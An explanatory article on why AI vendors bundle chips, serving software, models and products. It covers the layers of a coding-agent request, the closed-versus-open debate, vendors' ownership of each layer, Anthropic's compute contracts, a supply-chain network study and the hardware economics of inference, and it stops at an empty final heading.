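# Why AI vendors bundle chips, inference and products, and what this means for control and accountability

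## What does it mean to sell an AI system rather than a model?

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets through training. The weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), runs software that sends them requests, and provides a user interface. An AI system is the weights plus the chips, software and interface. EU law also makes this distinction. Recital 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes models as components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and that need further parts, such as a user interface.

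OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increasingly sell systems. They train models, run them (which engineers call inference) and deliver the output inside their own products. Google also designs chips, and OpenAI has done so since 2026. This is usually called vertical integration. In economics, the term strictly means that one firm owns successive stages of supply, but for AI companies it often includes layers that a firm secures by long-term contract. Customers get a product whose parts fit together, but they leave many decisions to one company, and most of those decisions are invisible from outside. A coding agent, a program that reads, edits and tests software on a user's instruction, is a useful example of these decisions because a single task can pass through every layer dozens of times.

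### One request, layer by layer

A programmer might ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find a bug in a shop's checkout code, fix it and run the tests. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers, traces a nearly identical request through the company's machines.

The programmer types into the user interface, whose owner decides what the screen shows and when the person can interrupt. The interface is the easiest layer to swap. Claude Code, Anthropic's competing agent, comes as a terminal program, a desktop app, an editor extension and a Slack connection, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the loop behind all of them as identical. A speaker at the AI Engineer conference (2026) described putting Codex inside Claude Code, and inside the video game Doom, with the same harness underneath.

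The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Whoever owns the harness writes much of the model's input. The OpenAI engineer Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that Codex places a lot of text before the programmer's request. This text includes general instructions, often specific to the model, and a list of available tools. Another message describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which commands may run, and explains when to ask permission. Any standing instructions from the user or the project follow, along with the name of the current folder. Each item has a role that sets how much weight the model should give it, and the user's role ranks below the system's and the developer's.

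This package travels to OpenAI's servers through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a vendor's model. The API's owner decides who can use the service, how often, and which requests it refuses. The servers check the caller's identity and limits, then convert the text into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. They also set the order of the first items in the prompt and supply the system message, which has the highest priority and which the harness on the programmer's machine does not control. As the model starts processing the prompt, separate classifiers scan it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapon instructions. ByteByteGo reports that OpenAI streams answers from some models immediately and cuts them off if a check fails, but holds back answers from more sensitive models until the checks pass.

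Next, the serving software picks a machine. The router weighs how busy each machine is against whether it still holds the computed state of this conversation, which any other machine would have to recompute. The owner of this layer also decides how long to keep that state in memory and whether to use a small draft model to predict several tokens ahead for the large model to verify. All this should affect only the cost and speed of an answer, but sometimes the content changes too. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and InfoQ (2025) reported that a latent bug in the compiler for one of them, Google's TPU, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

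The accelerator applies the model's weights to the incoming tokens to produce new tokens one at a time. The developer who trains the weights decides what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The chip designer decides how much memory and networking to put beside the accelerator's arithmetic units, which limits how fast and how cheaply any model can run on it.

The model first returns a tool call, a request to search the code for the words "checkout timeout". The API turns the tokens into text, and the harness recognises the call, runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model. This repeats, often dozens of times and in theory more than a hundred on a heavy task, until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call and the programmer can reply. The owner of each tool decides what the agent can access and under what restrictions,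 and these owners may be different companies. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool; a tool that the user has connected from elsewhere must enforce its own guardrails.

Complaints about Claude in spring 2026 showed how much an AI system depends on its harness. Users said Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problem to three changes in its products. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the screen look frozen. On 26 March it shipped an optimisation meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, which hurt coding quality in combination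 with other prompt changes. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Its API and inference layer were unaffected, so a company calling the same models from its own harness should have noticed no change.

### The case that closed vendors have the advantage

In *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, Nathan Lambert argues that weights alone have rarely astonished anyone since GPT-4 in 2023, except in mathematical proofs and competition code. People are now impressed, he writes, by systems that think, search and act. Closed vendors can integrate every layer of such a system, "everything from the chips they run on" to the user interface. An open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download and run, must work on every inference setup, with many tools and for many purposes. Its maker could tune it to a single harness, but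 a model that works properly only inside its maker's product loses much of the point of being open.

In March, Lambert divided a system into weights, tools and harness. The tools are the environments the model acts in, such as search and code sandboxes, and the harness joins them to the model in a product that the user sees. This division is coarser than the path of the Codex request because it doesn't list the serving software and chips separately. In April, discussing what it would take to deploy a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Interconnects instead divided a system into weights, harness, and inference compute and software. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to match the closed products, because good open weights with a good open harness come close to being a system under the March division but still need chips and serving software under the April one.

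Lambert's evidence in March was mostly the experience of enjoying Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Codex with GPT 5.4. Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness are a better test. Codex is also less closed than it sounds, because its harness is open source and users can connect it to any server that implements the same API. Since the harness is public, OpenAI's advantage there comes from tuning it together with the model.

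Ben Thompson, the business analyst behind Stratechery, reached a similar conclusion by looking at profits. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), he argued that profits move away from the interchangeable parts of an industry and toward the integrated ones. If agents need a model and harness that fit each other, Anthropic and OpenAI should keep more of the profits than is expected by people who think models will become a commodity. The same week, Stratechery's *Please Listen to My Podcast* advertised an episode that discussed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with models from several makers, as evidence against this thesis. Others doubt that the fit is worth much, or that it will last. apenwarr's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026) transcribes a panel on which Mike Conover, chief executive of the research-software company Brightwave, called switching costs between models "very,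 very low" and predicted that agent harnesses would be gone in 18 months. Conover's product lets customers swap models, so this view suits his business. Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale took a middle position. He said that the big vendors are each building an iPhone, and that there is no equivalent of Android, whose pieces fit together less well but which anyone can assemble.

Lambert himself pointed out that the argument also favours openness in one way, because if weights alone do less, a lab gives away less by publishing them. Releasing weights would ruin a company that sells only access to a hosted model, but it does less damage when customers are paying for the product built around the model. Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese labs with open-weight models, sell coding subscriptions that are in high demand, because most people would rather pay for a cheap, working interface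 than set up the model themselves.

Lambert did not expect this to succeed. Nvidia has a solid reason to support open models because they help it sell more GPUs, but he could not name another company with as good a reason. By November 2026 he was even more pessimistic. Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much computing capacity that start-ups serving open models struggled to get chips, and the shortage left little price competition to make open models cheap. He wrote that in those conditions, closed labs with economies of scale and "integration from model to datacenter and chips will win". Unlike his claim in March, this one depends on scarcity and size rather than on how well the layers fit together, so it would be much weaker if chips became plentiful.

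### Owning, contracting, bundling and optimising

Talk of "full-stack" companies runs together four things that a firm can do separately.

A vendor can own several layers of an AI system without selling them together. Google designs the TPU and makes the Gemini models, but it also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, which uses them to run Claude, a competing model.

An AI vendor can contract for a layer of its system without owning it, as Anthropic does with chips. In 2025 Claude ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The contracts gave Anthropic capacity and a choice of suppliers, but it had to optimise for each platform separately while holding all three to the same standard of output.

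Bundling means selling several layers together, and a firm can bundle a layer it does not make. In March 2026 Microsoft announced E7, an office-software package at $99 per user per month, about twice the price of its previous top tier, and launched an agent called Copilot Cowork with it. Thompson describes the agent as essentially an enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and says Microsoft gave up its goal of working with any model for this product. A bundle becomes a tie when the customer cannot buy one part without the other. Anthropic bundles Claude with its harness, Claude Code, but does not tie them, because developers can also buy access to the model alone through its API.

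Finally, a firm that doesn't own all the layers can still design or tune them together for the performance of the whole, which is called end-to-end optimisation. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, to produce over 1,000 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Its earlier flagship models had managed about 65. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that the model became so fast that users were waiting for the ordinary processors that ran OpenAI's API. The engineers therefore rebuilt the API's side of the exchange to keep pace with Cerebras's chip. They kept one connection open and held the conversation in memory, so that each step handled only new material.

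Most real arrangements combine a vendor's own work with that of other companies. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip, it claimed a "full-stack advantage" in which every layer serves the same goal. OpenAI designed the chip, but Broadcom turned the design into silicon, Celestica contributed the boards and racks, and Microsoft and other partners are to deploy it in data centres. Microsoft will probably buy 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*. A company can thus design a layer while others own a large share of the machines.

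### Control and accountability

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work, said that the Jalapeño chip "gives OpenAI full stack control" (Axios, *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, 2026). "Control" covers three powers, and one party rarely holds all three over every layer.

A user's power to inspect an AI system ends at the vendor's servers. Claude Code users can open a plain-text log of every message, tool call and result on their own computers, and anyone can read the source code of Codex. But when an OpenAI model reasons before calling a tool, the programmer's machine receives only a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI can open. The harness sends the block back, still encrypted, with the next request.

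Control over changes to the system is split in a similar way. Users of Codex can replace its standing instructions, add tools and redirect it to another server. They cannot retrain the weights or change the system message that OpenAI's servers add. The vendor can change the parts it controls at any time. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code's users felt the effects of such changes for weeks before they had an explanation.

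Control also includes the power to stop the system or leave the vendor. The person at the keyboard can stop an agent easily. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and rewinding restores edited files, though Anthropic warns that rewinding cannot undo what the agent has already done to a remote database or a live service. How hard it is to move the work to another vendor depends on the layer the customer uses. A firm that calls a model through a common API may be able to switch in an afternoon. A firm that has built its routines around Copilot Cowork would probably find switching harder, because the agent's model and harness come as a pair.

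Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Anthropic's report on Claude Code gave an explanation, with dates and causes, and the company reset its subscribers' usage limits to make amends. But Anthropic chose what to disclose, and the only sanction available to readers was to cancel their subscriptions. Law can supply the missing obligation, and it assigns duties according to roles in the supply chain. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, and one organisation can be both. By these definitions, Microsoft appears to be the provider of Copilot Cowork, but Anthropic keeps the power to retrain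 the model inside it. A bank that buys the package for its staff is a deployer, which has its own duties but cannot inspect either company's servers.

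## Which vendors own which layers?

No AI vendor owns everything it needs to answer a request, but most of the large ones now own part of almost every layer. The table shows each company's position in December 2026. "Owned" means the company designs the layer or runs it itself, "contracted" means it relies on another company for it, and "absent" means it has no offering there. A cell marked both "owned" and "contracted" means the company uses its own version alongside another company's. For chips, "owned" refers only to the design.

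| Vendor | Chip design | Data centres | Model | Serving | Harness | End product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned (TPU) | Owned | Owned (Gemini) | Owned | Owned | Owned (Gemini app, Search) |
| OpenAI | Owned (Jalapeño) and contracted | Contracted | Owned (GPT) | Owned | Owned (Codex) | Owned (ChatGPT) |
| Anthropic | Contracted; own chip planned | Contracted | Owned (Claude) | Owned | Owned (Claude Code) | Owned (Claude apps) |
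| Microsoft | Owned (Maia) and contracted | Owned and contracted | Owned (MAI) and contracted | Owned | Owned and contracted | Owned (Copilot) |
| Amazon | Owned (Trainium) and contracted | Owned | Owned (Nova) and contracted | Owned (Bedrock) | Owned | Owned (Alexa) |
| Meta | Owned (MTIA) and contracted | Owned and contracted | Owned (Muse Spark) | Owned | Owned | Owned (Meta AI) |
| SpaceX/xAI | Contracted (Nvidia) | Owned | Owned (Grok) | Owned | Owned (Cursor) | Owned (Grok, Cursor) |
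| Nvidia | Owned | Contracted | Owned (Nemotron) | Owned | Owned (developer toolkits) | Absent |
| DeepSeek with Huawei | Owned by Huawei (Ascend) | Owned by Huawei | Owned by DeepSeek | Owned by DeepSeek | Owned by DeepSeek | Owned by DeepSeek (chat app) |

The vendors own similar software layers but differ in the physical layers. All of them have a model and the means to serve it, and all but Nvidia sell a product to ordinary users. OpenAI and Anthropic own their software from the serving layer up, but other companies own the data centers it runs in. Nvidia's main business, by contrast, is chips.

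The last row covers two separate companies, neither of which owns the other. DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that releases its model weights, and Huawei designs accelerators that can run them. Together they cover all the layers by co-operating.

A vendor with an "owned" cell can still buy a lot from other companies in that layer. Microsoft has its own models, but its Copilot Cowork agent depends on Anthropic's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of ties between AI organisations. The database includes press reports that Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. It also lists a $10 billion cloud contract that Meta, which runs its own data centres, signed with Google.

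### Designing a chip without making it

Google has the most established chip programme of the companies that also sell a leading model. Even so, Broadcom, an American chip company, helped develop its TPU chip, and Google extended the collaboration to 2031 in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

OpenAI worked with the same partner, and the two companies took nine months to get Jalapeño from a first design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. When OpenAI announced the chip on 24 June 2026, engineering samples were running models in the lab, and the company planned a first deployment by the end of the year. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Axios reported that this first generation is for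 inference rather than training. OpenAI therefore still needs other companies' chips to train its models, and the "owned" in its row covers only part of the work.

Anthropic followed on 5 August, after rumours of a chip had circulated since April. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) relays a spokesperson's statement to Business Insider that the company would design a processor jointly with its future models. Anthropic was recruiting processor designers and engineers to check that designs work before manufacture. One job advertisement described simulations in which Claude would learn to do some of that checking. The Information had reported that Samsung might manufacture the chip. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, counted Anthropic as joining Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google.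 That seems early, because Anthropic had confirmed only a plan and was still hiring the team, so the table lists its chips as contracted.

A company that designs its own accelerator depends less on Nvidia but more on the few firms that turn designs into silicon. Broadcom works for both Google and OpenAI, so a delay at Broadcom could hold up two competing vendors at once. If Anthropic used Samsung, its chips would have a different manufacturer from OpenAI's, though Samsung has a much smaller share of contract chipmaking than the market leader, according to SiliconANGLE.

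### SpaceX buys a harness and Meta keeps its weights

SpaceX acquired most of its layers by buying other companies. Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, as Cen and colleagues record. These deals gave SpaceX data centres, a model called Grok and an audience, but it had few business customers and no coding agent to match Codex or Claude Code.

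Cursor, a coding assistant launched in 2023 by the San Francisco start-up Anysphere, supplied both. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it. In June, a week after SpaceX's shares began trading, the company told regulators that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. WTOP (2026) suggested that Cursor's distribution to expert software engineers was part of the appeal. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

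Cursor said it made the deal for computing power. It expected access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" to produce stronger models that would also cost less to run, and it offered Grok 4.6, released two days before the closing, as an early example of what the companies could build together. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that Cursor's statement included no figures and no product commitment beyond that model. SpaceX now owns the harness, but a single model released before the merger is weak evidence that the harness and model work better together as a result.

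Meta changed its position without buying anything. Its Llama models were open-weight, but in 2026 it did not release the weights of their successor, Muse Spark. Meta's cell in the table is the same because it owned its model before and after, but everybody else can use Muse Spark only through services that Meta controls. This fits poorly with Lambert's argument that a lab loses less by publishing weights when customers are paying for a product, since Meta earns its money from products.

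### Investors, landlords and customers

Many of the strongest ties in the industry don't appear in the table because they are contracts and minority shareholdings. Anthropic's ties are the best documented, since it had to disclose them in its Form S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

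The next table compares what Anthropic pays each partner with the money that comes back from that partner. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments, taken from the amended prospectus of 2 November. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives the Google funding and the Broadcom notes, taken from the attached contracts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a secondary source, gives the Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia investments.

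| Partner | What Anthropic pays for | Money from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion of computing, April 2026 to July 2033 | Funding, of which Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more on milestones |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Up to $5 billion |
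| Nvidia | GPUs that Anthropic rents from other companies | Up to $10 billion |
| Broadcom | Leased chips | Up to $42 billion in notes that stand in for rent |

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract early only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract is looser in one respect, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The amount committed to Microsoft has grown from the $30 billion the companies announced in November 2025.

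These three contracts come to $276.2 billion, less than a third of the total Anthropic has signed for. Between May and October 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. SpaceX also bought Cursor to compete with Claude Code, so it is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. Smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda also have contracts with Anthropic.

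Anthropic's latest purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to the 10 November amendment covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at the pace of its third-quarter revenue, which was $17.0 billion.

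Some reports give lower totals. When the first prospectus appeared in October, Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip leases and reported up to $750 billion. Even the November figures may understate the plans, because at the start of that month Anthropic's list of obligations still left out further TPU capacity from Google for 2028 to 2031, estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion.

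Capacity is harder to determine than money. In its announcement about Google and Broadcom, Anthropic promises "multiple gigawatts", measured by the electricity the machines draw, for its next generation of computing. The research group Epoch AI traced the borrowing behind one portion, more than one gigawatt of TPU systems to go with five data centres from Fluidstack. Roughly $35 billion of debt pays for the TPU systems, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom has agreed to support much of that debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying.

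Broadcom has a similar arrangement. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Instead of paying the fee in cash, it can issue Broadcom a note for the amount, with interest at 9 percent a year, or 13 percent during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt rather than collecting it in cash each quarter. Anthropic can therefore get chips now and pay later, but its ability to pay depends on how well Claude sells. Outsiders can see this structure but not all its terms, because Anthropic blacked out the price per group of chips and the revenue targets attached to Google's money.

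Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and some of that money can come back to it indirectly as sales, because Anthropic pays SpaceX and others for computing and those companies buy their GPUs from Nvidia. Amazon also gains in two ways, from its stake in Anthropic and from Anthropic's spending. It has capped the stake at 12 percent, which would be worth about $116 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June. That is close to the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years.

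None of this gives the partners formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", which presumably includes the cloud companies. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The partners' influence comes instead from their contracts. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

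Anthropic has tried to loosen these ties in two ways. It spent years building what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips across several clouds. This is why the table marks its serving as owned, although the machines are not. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. But partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing for $125.2 billion over five years, so the programme mostly changes whom it leases from.

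The S-1 is better evidence than the announcements that usually supply such figures, because Anthropic is legally responsible for what it tells investors in it. Announced figures can vary widely, even for a single deal. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents from 13 publishers describing Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026. Some gave a figure of up to $100 billion and others about $20 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive said the larger sum was "never a commitment".

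### A map of the whole network

Cen and colleagues tried to find out whether such ties are typical of the industry. They searched Google for partnerships, investments, acquisitions and similar deals involving 36 model developers, repeating the search for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They downloaded more than 13,000 documents and ran a language model over each one twice to list the parties, type and direction of every relationship it described. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random entries by hand. Forty-five were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that the researchers could no longer check.

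Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). OpenAI ranks first when links to well-connected organisations count for more, and Nvidia ranks first by the number of organisations within two steps downstream of it.

These rankings partly reflect where the researchers looked. All fifteen of the most connected firms were among the 36 starting points, including Snowflake, a data company ranked eighth. TSMC was not a starting point and is not on the list, although its factories make much of the industry's hardware. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage favours the area around large model developers. They also relied on public, mostly English-language pages from Google searches in San Francisco, so they probably missed private deals and much of the Chinese industry. Another of their measures corrects for some of this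 by scoring how close a firm is to the supplying end of the chain. On that measure, TSMC ranks first and Broadcom sixth among firms that provide goods or services, which fits the dependence of the chip designers described above.

The most connected tenth of companies account for 80 percent of the links between companies. Cen and colleagues also calculate a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition economists define as the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. That number is about 18 for computing and hardware, which includes 740 companies, and about 28 for models, which includes 1,204, so hardware is more concentrated by this measure. The index is based on each company's share of reported links, so a $100 billion chip contract counts the same as a small pilot project. They expect that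 weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

They also conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence for this is weaker. The share of the top tenth has grown since the end of 2023, as has the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. But both can rise just because the network has gained many small firms that the press mentions once or twice. The number of equal-sized firms implied by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index also rose, which indicates less concentration.

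The map is most useful for showing that ties like Anthropic's last for years and overlap. Documents from 44 months link Anthropic with Google, as an investment in 40 of those months and as a supply relationship in 34. Microsoft and OpenAI are linked in all 48 months of the study. Some ties form longer chains. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Cen and colleagues give eight examples of such close or circular relationships, found by querying the database. They do not count the circular relationships or total the money involved, so the examples establish that circular financing exists among the largest firms but not how much of the industry's revenue depends on it.

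## What is gained by designing chips, serving software and models together?

Vendors argue that they can make AI faster and cheaper by designing chips, serving software and models together. This claim is easier to judge with some knowledge of how a chip answers a request, which it does in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, often thousands of tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

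Prefill and decode use the same weights, but different parts of the chip limit their speed. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on thousands of tokens, so the limit is how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it fetches the same weights to produce one token for each user, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, therefore usually limits decode.

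### The arithmetic of decode

If a model uses 100 billion parameters (individual weights) for each token and stores each parameter in 8 bits (one byte), the chip must read 100 gigabytes to generate a token. With a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, that takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 80 tokens a second. If the chip costs $3 an hour, a million tokens at that rate cost about $10.40.

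Serving one user at a time is wasteful, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to many users' tokens. In a batch of 64 users, each still gets 80 tokens a second, but the total approaches 5,120 and the cost falls to about $0.16 per million tokens. Storing the weights in 4 bits halves the reading time, which doubles each user's speed and cuts the cost to about $0.08.

Real systems fall short of these figures, partly because arithmetic also takes time, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists a bandwidth of 8.6 terabytes a second for Google's TPU 8i inference chip and a peak of 10.1 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) on 4-bit numbers. On such a chip, arithmetic would become the limit at a batch of about 290 users. A single 10,000-token prompt would need 0.2 seconds of arithmetic but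 only 6 milliseconds to read the weights, so arithmetic limits prefill even with one user.

The example also leaves out stored context. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation in its KV cache, which it reads each time it generates a new token. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation generally needs its own cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed. At the first model's rate, a 100,000-token conversation would fill 39 gigabytes. Sixty-four such conversations would fill 2.5 terabytes, far more than one accelerator holds, and reading all that would add about 300 milliseconds to the time each token takes. At the newer rate, the 64 caches fit in 5.7 gigabytes.

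The price per token also omits the costs of prefill, the network between chips, and the hours when a machine has too few users to fill a batch.

### Design choices that cross layers

**Number formats.** A 4-bit model takes up less memory on any chip, but it speeds up the arithmetic only if the chip can multiply 4-bit numbers quickly. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip peaks at 13.4 petaflops in its 4-bit format and 3.4 in its 8-bit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, so a model that needs 8 bits can reach only about a quarter of the peak speed. To use the faster format, developers must train the model to work with less precise numbers, and the chip must support that format. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training most of a model's weights for 4 bits while keeping the numbers those weights multiply at 8 bits. Existing chips handle this mixture no faster than 8-bit arithmetic, though DeepSeek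 calculates that future chips could be a third more efficient.

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts layout, which divides much of the network into "experts" and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time. Because different tokens need different experts, requests in a batch no longer all share the same weights. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a remedy, which is to spread the experts over a pool of accelerators and combine enough users' requests to keep each expert busy. The model's designers choose the number and size of the experts, the serving software balances the load, and the links between chips must carry tokens fast enough. DeepSeek wrote a single kernel, a program that runs on the accelerator, to overlap this communication with the computation.

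A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and the design of its attention mechanism determines how large a cache it needs to store information about them. Chip designers must decide how much memory to provide for this cache, and the serving software controls what stays there. Google put 384 megabytes of very fast memory on the TPU 8i itself. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized this memory for the caches of reasoning models. It could hold the cache for about 430,000 tokens with DeepSeek's newest model, but fewer than 1,000 with its first, which needs far more memory per token.

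In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them together. This is faster because generating tokens one at a time leaves arithmetic units idle, so the large model can check eight tokens in little more time than it takes to generate one. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a scheme in which seven draft steps and one pass of the large model yield up to eight tokens. In its worked example, this would raise one user's limit from 80 tokens a second to 640, before accounting for drafting time and wrong guesses. OpenAI expects a three- to fivefold gain in practice. The draft model's output must closely match that of the particular large model it serves, the software must set how many guesses to check, and the chip must run a tiny model without delay.

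A vendor can run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, tuning each group for its job. *SPAD* (2025) proposes a separate chip for each phase, both derived from one design so that existing software needs little change. Splitting the phases requires the serving software to predict how much of each kind of work will arrive, and the network to move every cache between the groups. Sending the 39-gigabyte cache from the earlier example over a link of 600 gigabytes a second would take 65 milliseconds, while a cache at DeepSeek's newest rate would take about 0.15 milliseconds. The attention design therefore affects whether splitting is worthwhile.

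**Network topology.** Google's training chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to cross 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. That suits training, where chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours, but in a mixture-of-experts model any chip may need to send data to any other. Google's TPU 8i uses a different network, Boardfly, in which no message crosses more than seven links. Google reports up to 50 percent lower delay on communication-heavy work. The network's designers need to know how the model spreads its experts across chips, and the serving software needs to place the experts to suit the network.

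The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls designing models and hardware together the field's most productive frontier. It also lists open problems, such as keeping the hardest models accurate with very low-precision numbers.

### How far DeepSeek got without a chip

DeepSeek designs its models around chips that other companies make. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company chose the attention mechanism, the mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit training and even the layout of the network connecting the chips to suit the limits of its hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took this further. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token and 10 percent of the key-value cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed.

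V4.1-Flash followed within months and cut the main cache to about a quarter of V4-Flash's. DeepSeek did this by letting several layers share one stored record and storing that record at 4-bit precision. It also divided the model into two halves so that most prompt tokens skip much of the second half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading the prompt (prefill) and 16 billion when generating output (decode). This suits agents, which read far more text than they write.

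Another saving came from the serving software. Every layer of the model keeps a detailed record of the most recent tokens. DeepSeek used to store these records on disk for some conversations, but now rebuilds them. Rebuilding them exactly would require reprocessing 40 windows of text, one for each layer, so DeepSeek reprocesses one window and accepts an approximation. Together with the other changes, this cuts the stored cache to about an eighth of V4-Flash's. The shortcut would be risky for a company that ran the model without knowing it well, but DeepSeek could test the effect on the model's answers, and it reports a negligible loss of quality.

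These are DeepSeek's own measurements, but it has published the weights, so outsiders can run the model and check many of them. The results show that a lab can gain a lot by designing models and serving software together on chips it buys. But some improvements still depend on the chipmaker. For example, DeepSeek has to wait for one to speed up the mixed 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

### What OpenAI has shown about Jalapeño

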